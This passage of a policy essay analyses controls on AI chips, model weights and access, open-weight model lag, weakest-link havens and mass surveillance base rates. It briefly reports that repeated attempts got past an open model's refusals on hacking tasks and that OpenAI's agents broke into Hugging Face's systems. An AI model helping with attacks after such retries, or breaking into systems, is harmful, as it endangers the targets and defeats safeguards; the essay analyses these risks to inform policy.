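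The claim is most convincing for pandemics, which would endanger both countries. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Such a ban would do little to weaken the great powers militarily, because each could keep its own models. But some companies would lose a lot of business. Chinese developers, for example, publish many of the strongest open-weight models and win users by doing so.

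Chips are a harder subject for cooperation, because American controls exist mainly to keep them out of China. The United States would be asking China to help track chips that it does not want China to have. Some proposals would also make chips stop working if they crossed a border or their licence lapsed. Whoever issued the licences could then switch off another country's computers, which would give that country a reason to build its own chips.

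### Licences and location checks

American export rules restrict sales of advanced chips to China and certain other countries. Chinese firms got round them by renting computing power from foreign data centres equipped with Nvidia chips (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). In November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, issued a rule against this. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements.

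Under the rule, exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that will give companies from China or other listed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if the data centre changes how it uses them.

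None of this is aimed at small groups. A cult could rent one server with eight chips and stay far below the threshold. The threshold also counts only computing power supplied to companies from the listed countries. The rule could still help indirectly by making it harder for developers in those countries to train dangerous models that they then publish.

Export controls also depend on knowing where the chips end up. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET at Georgetown University, calls it indisputable that smugglers are diverting AI chips to China and other unauthorised countries, though nobody knows how many. It recommends checking chips' locations by timing signals. A trusted computer in Singapore, for example, sends a coded message to a chip, which returns an answer signed with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the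 round trip takes no more than four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A smuggler cannot speed up the signal, so to make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore, he would have to extract its key. He could also disconnect the chip, which would make investigators suspicious but would not tell them where it is.

CSET therefore also wants physical inspections. It concludes that governments could introduce location checks at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost, but that policymakers have given too little attention to the checks' significant shortcomings.

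The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software.

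Location checks were not yet compulsory in early December 2026. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders had just agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post on a March version, objects that "periodic" audits would satisfy the act. An owner who expects an audit can move smuggled chips out beforehand. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits to prevent similar evasion.

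### Locking up the weights

Stealing a model, like stealing a cyber weapon, means copying it, so the original stays in place. The theft can be quick, since a 500-gigabyte file takes a little over an hour to send at one gigabit a second. Companies can slow a thief down by limiting how much data leaves their computers and how many employees can reach the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend vetting staff more closely, because some people in the industry believe everybody should have access to AI and might leak a model on principle.

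They do not think companies can keep out the most capable foreign intelligence services. Trying could take years and drive away foreign researchers, including the many Chinese nationals who work at American AI companies. They worry more about a public leak than about theft by a superpower. A rival government that steals a model has reasons to keep it to itself, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

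Legal requirements for securing model weights are limited. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they secure the weights of unreleased models. The American government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required export licences for the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the government never enforced it, and the November rule formally rescinded it. None of these measures prohibits a developer from publishing its own weights.

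### Who may use a model

Cloud companies rent out computing power, so they could check who is renting it and why. The November rule makes chip suppliers ask whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to companies from the listed countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a refusal to answer is a warning sign. These questions cover who owns the customer, but not what the customer plans to do. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access itself, but only the House of Representatives has passed it, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026).

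Developers can also release a model in stages, giving its most dangerous functions to a few trusted users first. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, from general release and offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Glasswing to find and fix software flaws. In June it opened Claude Fable 5 to everyone but limited Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners, as The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave the full cyber functions to a small group of testers and released a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

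Companies that release models in stages mostly do so voluntarily. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that a White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of closed models is also voluntary and reportedly leaves out open ones. In November, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives were still revising a bill that would set minimum federal safeguards.

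The American government can nevertheless force a company to withdraw a model. On 12 June, days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. It restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

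An order based on nationality is a poor tool against small actors, because an American acting alone would have kept his access if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. Such controls could require every customer to show identity documents, whatever they use the model for.

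### Why the controls weaken with time

Controls on chips buy time, because it keeps getting cheaper to reproduce what a model can do. If a capability costs C to reproduce today and the cost falls by a factor g each year, it will cost C/gᵗ after t years. The cost has fallen a thousandfold when gᵗ = 1,000, which happens after

t = ln(1000) / ln(g)

A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in about 6.3 years if g, the factor by which the cost falls each year, is 3, and in about 3.9 years if g is 6. A group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo could afford $1 million.

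Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which makes g about 2.8. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, so g could be from 1.8 to 5.3, and a thousandfold fall in the compute needed could take between four and nearly twelve years. Computing power also gets cheaper, and if its price fell by an eighth each year, the top of the range for g would rise to 6. The eight-month estimate rests on tests of how well models predict text, which may be a poor guide to how quickly it becomes cheaper to build a model that can help with a weapon.

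More recent models show the same trend. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, took less than a third of GPT-4's training compute. But it scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, against 126 for GPT-4 in 2023. Developers can also train a new model on an existing one's answers, which makes catching up even cheaper.

The leading companies will probably stay ahead, but that does not solve the problem. The level of skill a model needs to help somebody start a pandemic does not rise when the best models improve, so once cheap models reach that level, they will remain able to help.

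### How open release shortens the wait

A small group that cannot afford to train a model can use one whose weights a richer developer has published. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was about 8 points on Epoch's index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking skills, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a security expert, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. When models attacked simulated company networks by themselves, including one attack that would take a human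 expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI had previously found gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The gap between open and closed models may not be closing steadily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and a slightly longer one in May 2026. In October 2026 it put the lag in hacking skills at 6 to 7 months, at the upper end of AISI's range. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show.

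AISI also warns that its results do not predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later tested Kimi K3 together, and it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the American leaders by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

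Even by the longer estimates, open release cuts the wait from years to months. The user then pays only to run the model. In AISI's tests, one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models.

### The dispute over open weights

Open-weight models have advantages. AISI points out that a user can run one without sending any data to its developer, and can adapt it to a particular task. Researchers can study its weights, which some kinds of safety research require. The developer also cannot change or withdraw the user's copy. People who lost Fable 5 overnight in June have reason to value that, especially if they live outside the United States. Open weights also spread power, because otherwise a few companies and governments decide who may use the technology.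 That should appeal to anyone who shares Deudney's fear of unchecked rulers.

Supporters of open models add that defenders can use them too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts them, used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the French organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

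The case for limiting the release of model weights is that a developer who publishes them can no longer see how people use the model, ban anyone or correct a weak safeguard. Users can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and sometimes they don't need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but a small number of repeated attempts got past the refusals. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing at all.

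Attackers and defenders are on more equal terms in computer security than in biology, because patches reach computers much faster than vaccines reach people. This favours a narrow limit on publishing models with dangerous biological skills, close to what Hendrycks and colleagues propose, over a general ban on open weights. The line is hard to draw because much of the knowledge that would help an attacker also helps researchers develop medicines. Developers could leave the most dangerous material out of the training data, so that anyone who removes a model's safeguards can learn less from it.

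### Watching the people who use AI

Controls on chips and weights intrude mainly on companies and their staff. Controls on access affect everyone who uses a model, because software has to read each request to decide which to refuse. If a billion people use AI models, a round number for illustration, that is one person in eight, compared with one in 4,000 in the similar illustration for synthetic DNA. The requests also reveal much more than DNA orders do, since people discuss their private lives with chatbots. Users can choose another service, and companies rather than governments do the reading, but they still collect information on a large part of the population without suspecting anyone.

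How intrusive it is to screen users' messages depends on what the company keeps. A filter could check each message and store nothing. But someone planning an attack can divide the project into harmless-looking questions and spread them over weeks, much as a buyer can split a DNA order among suppliers. To notice the pattern, the company has to store conversations and link them to an account.

Stored conversations can also serve purposes unrelated to safety. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats, including ones that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. The order lasted until September.

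Identity checks can be much narrower, applying only to people who need restricted functions. Hendrycks and colleagues want verified researchers, such as virologists who study pathogens, to have access to functions that are closed to anonymous accounts. A company could also ban a verified user who tried to get round the safeguards, and that user could not simply return under another name.

Reporting a user to the police is the most serious step, because a mistaken report can send officers to an innocent person's home. American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, but largely lets them decide when to report a suspected plan for violence. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the account of a user in Canada over violent content but decided the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. In February 2026 that user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler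 Ridge, British Columbia. A lower threshold might have alerted the police in time, but it would also lead to reports on many more people who write violent fiction or say things in anger they do not mean.

None of these checks apply to somebody who runs an open-weight model at home or uses a service in a country that does not require them. A patient attacker can wait a few months until an open model has the skills he wants. Monitoring would then mostly catch impatient or careless people, while companies would still be reading everybody else's conversations.

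## States that stay outside: havens and the weakest link

Governments can guard plutonium, screen DNA orders and restrict AI models only on their own territory, so a person who cannot get something in one country may look for it in another. A haven is a territory where individuals or small groups can obtain or use what other states control, because its government will not or cannot stop them. The harm one haven does depends on how the efforts of different states combine.

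### Sums, best efforts and weakest links

Economists call a benefit a public good when everyone enjoys it whether or not they helped pay for it. They traditionally assumed that the amount of such a good was the sum of everyone's contributions, but in 1983 Jack Hirshleifer worked out what happens under other rules. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with a city's defences. The city's safety may depend on the total effort of everyone building its wall. If attackers can climb over at the lowest point, it depends on the smallest effort. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the largest effort, so one good builder is enough.

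Scott Barrett, an economist then at Johns Hopkins University, applied these rules to states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cuts in greenhouse gases add up, because a tonne does the same harm wherever it comes from. Polio vaccines needed only a best effort, since an American charity paid for research that the whole world then used. In a weakest-link good, the party that contributes least sets the level for everyone. Barrett put defence against bioterrorism in this group, because a pathogen released in one country endangers all the others. Each government gets only a fraction of the benefit of its own prevention and cannot rely on the others to stop an attack, so he expected governments to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

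With a weakest-link good, no state gains by leaving the work to others. Varian shows that if every state has the same costs and the same stake, each will choose the level of effort that is best for all, provided that it expects the others to do so too. Problems arise when states differ. Suppose that a shared defence fails with probability e⁻ˣ, where x is the effort of the state that does least. A state that would lose v if the defence failed, and pays c for each unit of effort, will add effort until v × e⁻ˣ = c. It therefore accepts a failure probability of c/v.

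If effort costs 1 a unit everywhere, and failure would cost a rich state 1,000 and a poor one 10, the rich state wants a failure probability of 0.1 per cent, but the poor one stops at 10 per cent. Any effort by the rich state beyond the poor state's level is wasted. The best probability for the two together is (1 + 1)/(1,000 + 10), or about 0.2 per cent. Reaching it would require the poor state to spend about 4 more units for a benefit worth about 1, while the rich state would gain about 98. The rich state would therefore benefit from paying for the poor state's extra effort.

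### How smallpox ended

Smallpox killed 1.5 to 2 million people in 1967, and it could be eradicated only if every country eliminated it. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) argues that countries should have had no reason to free-ride, because once the others had eliminated the disease, the last country could end it for good and stop vaccinating. But some countries lacked the means to eliminate it and needed outside help.

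Foreign donors gave $98 million to eradicate smallpox, and the countries where it was endemic spent $200 million, according to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods puts the benefit at $1.35 billion a year, worth $45 billion in total at a 3 per cent discount rate. That is 459 times what the donors gave and about 150 times the total spent. Yet when smallpox survived only in the Horn of Africa, voluntary contributions trickled in. A history of the campaign by participants called the gap between success and failure narrow. A lull in Sudan's civil war may have been essential to the campaign's success.

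Eradicating smallpox was also easier than guarding against small groups. Health workers could recognise the disease by its rash, whereas a secret laboratory leaves no such sign. Vaccination could end once the disease was eradicated, but states have to guard against terrorists indefinitely.

### One failure among 190

Suppose that any one of 190 states could let a catastrophe through, and that each has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding this over a decade. If their failures are independent, the chance that none fails is

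0.99¹⁹⁰ ≈ 15 per cent

If each state is 99.9 per cent reliable over a decade, the chance of a safe decade is about 83 per cent. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would require each state to be about 99.94 per cent reliable. If 99.9 per cent is instead each state's reliability over one year, the chance of ten safe years falls to 15 per cent.

Some states are less reliable than others, but the calculation treats them all alike. Suppose that 180 states are 99.99 per cent reliable and ten are only 90 per cent reliable. The chance that none fails is then about 34 per cent. Making the 180 perfect would raise it to only 35 per cent, but bringing the weak ten up to 99 per cent would raise it to 89 per cent.

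States' failures may not be independent. If every state relied on the same screening software, one trick could defeat them all. In the extreme case, where either all states fail or none does, the chance of a safe decade would be 99 per cent. Attackers who choose where to operate make a safe decade less likely. Plotters from many countries may gather in one known haven, and the reliability of the other 189 states then gives much less protection.

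The calculation also assumes that a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If only one failure in ten did so, perhaps because the attackers lacked skill or a vaccine arrived in time, each state's chance of causing a catastrophe would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The world would again have an 83 per cent chance of a safe decade, even if no government improved its policing.

### Bostrom's delinquent state

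Bostrom considers a biological black ball so powerful that a single malicious use could start a pandemic that kills billions. In that case, he writes, it would be unacceptable for even one state to fail to set up continuous surveillance and control of its citizens. He would call a state that refused "a delinquent member of the international community", even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy and it was admirably governed in every other way. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

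Bostrom writes that a state must have the machinery for surveillance "or whatever other mechanisms are necessary" to prevent malicious use with virtually perfect reliability. A state therefore has to watch its citizens only if nothing else works as well. Suppose one country forbids mass surveillance but prevents 99.9 per cent of attacks by strictly controlling DNA suppliers and laboratories, while another films everybody but prevents only 95 per cent because its police are corrupt. The second country is the weaker link. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" world, by contrast, there is no scarce material to control, so a state that refused surveillance might endanger everyone.

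A state's respect for privacy is a poor guide to whether it is a haven. In 2010 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that made telephone companies store everyone's call records for six months, and few people would call Germany a haven for that reason. Yet plotters can use well-run countries as well as lawless ones. Three of the four hijackers who flew the planes on 11 September had lived in Hamburg, and all four took flying lessons in the United States.

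It would also be hard to decide whether another country's safeguards work as well as surveillance. Catastrophes are so rare that a state with 99 per cent reliability and one with 99.9 per cent would both probably get through a decade without one. Foreign governments would have to judge by what they could see, such as cameras and arrests, and powerful states could treat their own methods as the standard. Bostrom accepts that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, it would be enough if one superpower could impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency.

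Varian's analysis suggests setting a standard of care in advance and penalising only those who fall below it, a rule that leaves less to the discretion of powerful states. In weakest-link problems, making whoever fails pay for all the damage does not generally produce the right amount of care. States could agree, for example, that every DNA supplier must screen its orders, and let each country choose how to enforce this. A country that met the standard would not also have to monitor its citizens.

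### When a haven matters

A haven is of little use to a nuclear terrorist unless he can get nuclear material there. He must then carry the material, or a heavy bomb, to the target, and each border gives another state a chance to stop him. If he crosses three borders, and guards at each have a 30 per cent chance of finding the material, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. One careless state therefore does not cancel the work of the others. But lax states can still help to spread the technology, as when A. Q. Khan's network sent centrifuge parts through Dubai, where export controls were weak.

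A pathogen can cross borders inside a traveller who does not know he is infected. In 2003 SARS spread from China around the world within weeks, after the Chinese authorities had kept the outbreak secret. Other states have a better chance of stopping an attack earlier, while plotters are still looking for DNA, equipment and skilled people. Lawless territories are usually short of all three, and of reliable electricity. The cult Aum Shinrikyo worked in Japan, where it could buy what it needed. The most dangerous haven for biological weapons may therefore be an orderly country with many laboratories and loose rules.

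A user can download an open-weight AI model from anywhere, without visiting the haven. These models trail closed ones by only months, so one permissive government can soon undo the restraint of the others.

But few countries can train the leading models. If ten countries could, and each was 99 per cent reliable, the chance that none would release a dangerous model would be about 90 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for 190 states. An agreement among a handful of governments could therefore achieve more for AI than for biology, at least until cheaper training lets more countries build such models. Someone who downloads a model to make a biological weapon still needs materials and a laboratory, which their own government can control.

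### Paying for weak states

Aid directly addresses the problem in the ten-weak-states example. It helped end smallpox, and American money helped secure Soviet nuclear material after 1991. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, notes that failed states can be weak links, so every nation has a reason to help others become stable. Barrett suggests that a stable community of states may itself be a public good.

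Aid is the remedy least like powerful states imposing their will on weaker ones, because the receiving government has to consent. But donors still decide what to pay for, so a rich country that fears a pandemic may offer laboratory guards to a country whose people are dying of malaria.

Donors can also destroy the trust that aid depends on. In 2011 the CIA used a fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan to look for Osama bin Laden. Militants later banned polio vaccination in areas they controlled, and gunmen murdered vaccinators, in one of the last countries where polio was still circulating. The search for bin Laden had damaged polio eradication, which also depends on the weakest link. Aid also doesn't help when a government could close a haven but prefers not to.

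### Blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 group of rich countries set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It publishes two lists of countries that fall short of them. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their weaknesses by set dates. For those on the "blacklist", FATF (2025) urges all governments to make banks check transactions more closely and, in the most serious cases, to take countermeasures.

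The FATF cannot give banks orders. American banks' legal duties come from American law, as National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains. The FATF's lists still matter because banks and investors avoid risk. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

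The FATF's first list named 23 countries and territories in 2000 and 2001, and by 2006 all of them had done enough to come off it. Russia, for example, passed new laws and left the list in 2002. Côte d'Ivoire left the grey list in October 2026 after two years on it. It had tightened its supervision of banks, made company ownership easier to trace and prosecuted more cases, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

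The results are weaker where governments lack skilled officials or do not care about foreign banks. In the least developed countries, assessors rated effectiveness as low for 84 per cent of the outcomes they examined, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. North Korea has faced calls for countermeasures since 2011 without changing course. Iran is also on the blacklist, and the FATF is still asking it to make financing terrorism a crime, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). Myanmar, the last country to leave the original list, in 2006, is back on the blacklist.

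About 40 members decide on the lists, while FATF (2026) counts more than 200 jurisdictions in its wider network. Members undergo the same inspections as everyone else. Two of them, Turkey and South Africa, have spent time on the grey list, and the FATF has just approved an evaluation of the United States. This is closer to mutual restraint than a list that one government draws up alone, although most of the countries that must follow the standards had little part in writing them.

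The standards also require banks to identify their customers and monitor their transactions. A blacklist can therefore spread surveillance of ordinary people to countries whose citizens never asked for it. If states copied the method for biology, they could avoid much of this by judging each country on whether its DNA suppliers screen orders.

### Stopping ships

In December 2002 Spanish sailors boarded the *So San*, a ship carrying 15 North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. The missiles were for Yemen, which had bought them legally, so the United States let the ship continue. The following May, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI). Its participants promise to stop suspicious weapons cargoes in their own ports, waters and airspace, and to consider letting others board ships that fly their flags. The initiative has no treaty, headquarters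 or budget.

On the high seas, a navy normally needs the consent of the country whose flag a ship flies before boarding it. The United States therefore signed boarding agreements with 11 countries, including Panama and Liberia, where many foreign owners register their ships. Under the agreements with Panama and Liberia, American officers may board a suspect ship if they ask for permission and receive no answer within two hours.

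In October 2003 the German owner of the *BBC China* diverted the ship to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts on their way from A. Q. Khan's network to Libya. Officials have disagreed about whether the Proliferation Security Initiative deserves credit for the seizure, because American and British intelligence services were already following Khan. More than 100 states now endorse the initiative, but China has stayed out and questions its legality.

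The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) mostly respects consent, since each state acts under its own law and flag states choose whether to sign boarding agreements. The agreements are formally reciprocal, though Liberia is unlikely to board an American freighter. A more serious limit is that searches at sea, which suit centrifuges and missiles, would rarely find a vial of bacteria and cannot find a model file sent over the internet.

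### Sanctions

Sanctions can persuade one government to close a haven, but the terrorists can move to another. In April 1996 the UN Security Council imposed diplomatic sanctions on Sudan for sheltering men suspected of trying to kill Egypt's president. The next month Sudan, under American and Saudi pressure, made bin Laden leave, and he went to Afghanistan. In 1999 the Council froze the Taliban's funds and banned most flights by their airline to make them hand him over. The Taliban, who had far less trade to lose than Sudan's government, kept him, and Al Qaeda attacked the United States less than two years later.

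The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, made staying outside expensive by restricting trade in ozone-destroying chemicals between members and non-members. It took effect only when states that used two-thirds of these chemicals had joined, so outsiders faced the loss of a large market. From 1990 members also paid poorer countries' extra costs of complying. A treaty on Atlantic tuna tried trade restrictions too, but it had only about 35 members, so fishing countries could sell their catch elsewhere.

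States could use the same design for laboratory equipment. Members would sell DNA synthesizers only to countries that require screening, and would help poor countries pay for the checks. This would work only if nearly all the manufacturing countries joined. If members wrote the rules together and applied them to themselves, the penalties would still be a form of mutual restraint. Security Council sanctions are less equal, because the permanent members can veto sanctions against themselves and their friends.

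### Force without consent

Some governments hold that a state under attack may strike a group in another country, without that country's consent, if that country is "unable or unwilling" to stop the group. They base this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. The United States used the argument in September 2014 to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria. Several of its allies accept the doctrine, but other states, including Mexico, have warned that it weakens the Charter's ban on force.

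The invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 is the best evidence that force can close a haven. It broke up Al Qaeda's camps, and American troops found a laboratory near Kandahar that the group had begun building to make anthrax. But the haven reopened when the Taliban returned to power in 2021, after twenty years of war. A year later, an American drone killed Al Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, at a house in Kabul.

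The United States probably made a mistake in August 1998 when it destroyed the Al-Shifa factory in Khartoum, Sudan's capital, with missiles. Officials said that a soil sample contained an ingredient of the nerve agent VX and that the factory had links to bin Laden. The factory made medicines, and the United States never published convincing proof that it made anything else.

In such cases the attacking government decides whether the other state is unable or unwilling to act, and whether the evidence is good enough. Cuba accused Luis Posada Carriles of organising the 1976 bombing of a Cuban airliner, which killed 73 people. He denied it, and spent his last years in Florida after an American judge blocked his deportation to Cuba or Venezuela. Cuba could have called the United States unwilling to act, but nobody expected it to attack Florida. Only strong states can use the doctrine, and they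 use it against weaker ones. It gives them the power over other countries that Craig wants for a world state, without the common laws that could limit it.

Force also works better against some havens than others. Bombing an enrichment plant can set a nuclear programme back by years, but no strike can recall a virus that has left the laboratory or a model that people have already downloaded. To stop those threats, a government would have to strike before anyone had been harmed, relying on evidence that might be no better than the soil sample from Al-Shifa.

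## Mass surveillance: detection, false alarms and abuse

Mass surveillance might identify plotters whom no neighbour or supplier has reported, but it stops an attack only if four steps succeed. The state must collect a record of something the plotter does, such as a message or a purchase. Software or an analyst must flag that record as suspicious. An investigator must then recognise that the person is dangerous, and officers must reach the plotter in time.

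Surveillance can miss plotters at each step. Suppose the state collects revealing records on 95 per cent of plotters, software flags 99 per cent of those records, investigators correctly identify 90 per cent of the flagged plotters, and officers reach 95 per cent of those in time. The system then stops about 80 per cent of plotters (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.95), even though its software is nearly perfect.

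Salman Abedi, who killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester in 2017, got past the third step. MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, had investigated him and closed his case. At the time, it had about 3,000 active suspects and another 20,000 whose cases it had closed. If following one person round the clock takes 20 officers, following all 23,000 would have taken 460,000, nearly four times the number of police officers in England and Wales.

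### A thousand innocent people for each plotter

Suppose 100 people in a country of 100 million are planning mass murder. That is one in a million, the share Bostrom guessed for his apocalyptic residual. The state tests everybody, and the test flags 99 per cent of plotters and 0.1 per cent of innocent people.

Plotters flagged: 0.99 × 100 = 99

Innocent people flagged: 0.001 × 99,999,900 ≈ 100,000

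The test flags about 1,000 innocent people for each plotter, so a flagged person has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem because it arises from how rare plotters are.

How much this matters depends on what happens to the people flagged. If an analyst spends an hour on each file, fewer than 60 full-time analysts could review them all in a year. False alarms matter more if flagged people are jailed. Bostrom imagines that, after cities had been destroyed, the public might support jailing 100 innocent people for each plotter. At that ratio, a country that caught 99 plotters would jail up to 9,900 innocent people. To stay within that limit, the test could wrongly flag only about 0.01 per cent of 100 million innocent people, a tenth of the rate assumed above.

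If a second test's mistakes were unrelated to the first's, the people flagged by both would be 98 plotters and about 100 innocent people. But the mistakes usually are related. Both tests will flag a crime novelist who reads about poisons, because both use the same reading records. The state must also keep testing people, since someone harmless in March may be plotting in June. If the test ran every day and made fresh mistakes each time, it would produce 100,000 false alarms a day.

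Lowering the threshold for suspicion catches more plotters but also flags more innocent people. If the suspicion scores of plotters and of everyone else followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold low enough to flag the 99.9987 per cent of plotters that Bostrom's worst cases require would also flag about 11 per cent of innocent people, or 11 million people in this country.

### Two American programmes

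The best public evidence on whether surveillance finds terrorists comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency with members from both parties. In 2014 the Board, which had access to classified files, examined two National Security Agency (NSA) programmes and reached very different conclusions about them.

Under the first programme, some telephone companies gave the NSA nearly all their call records every day. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. An analyst could search for a number once one of 22 designated officials had found reasonable grounds to link it to terrorism. The search returned the number's contacts, their contacts, and those contacts' contacts. If every phone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach about a million numbers.

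In *Statement of David Medine* (2014), the board's chairman told Congress that the board had not found a single case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation of a threat to the United States. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. It mainly supplied extra leads on people the FBI already suspected and showed that foreign plots had no American connection. The board recommended closing it, although two of the five members disagreed. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The NSA spent about $100 million on a narrower replacement, which produced 15 intelligence reports in four years, and then shut it down.

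The second programme operated under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Analysts choose particular foreigners abroad and make American companies hand over their calls and emails. In September 2009 the NSA was reading the email of an Al Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to him urgently asking about the right mixture for explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York, where he and others planned to bomb the subway within days. PCLOB reviewed about thirty cases in which Section 702 had provided the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots, and about twenty in which it had supported an existing investigation. By a rough count, these cases led to well over a hundred arrests.

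PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) judged the programme valuable and found no evidence of intentional abuse. It also concluded that parts of the programme came close to being unconstitutional, partly because analysts collect an unknown number of messages that Americans send to the targets.

The second programme did so much better partly because its analysts start with people they already know something about, which raises the base rate of plotters. If one target in a hundred were a plotter, the test in the earlier example would flag ten plotters for each innocent person, instead of 1,000 innocent people for each plotter. Section 702 is therefore good evidence for following up contacts of known terrorists but weak evidence for watching everybody. The programme would probably not have found a loner who wrote to nobody abroad.

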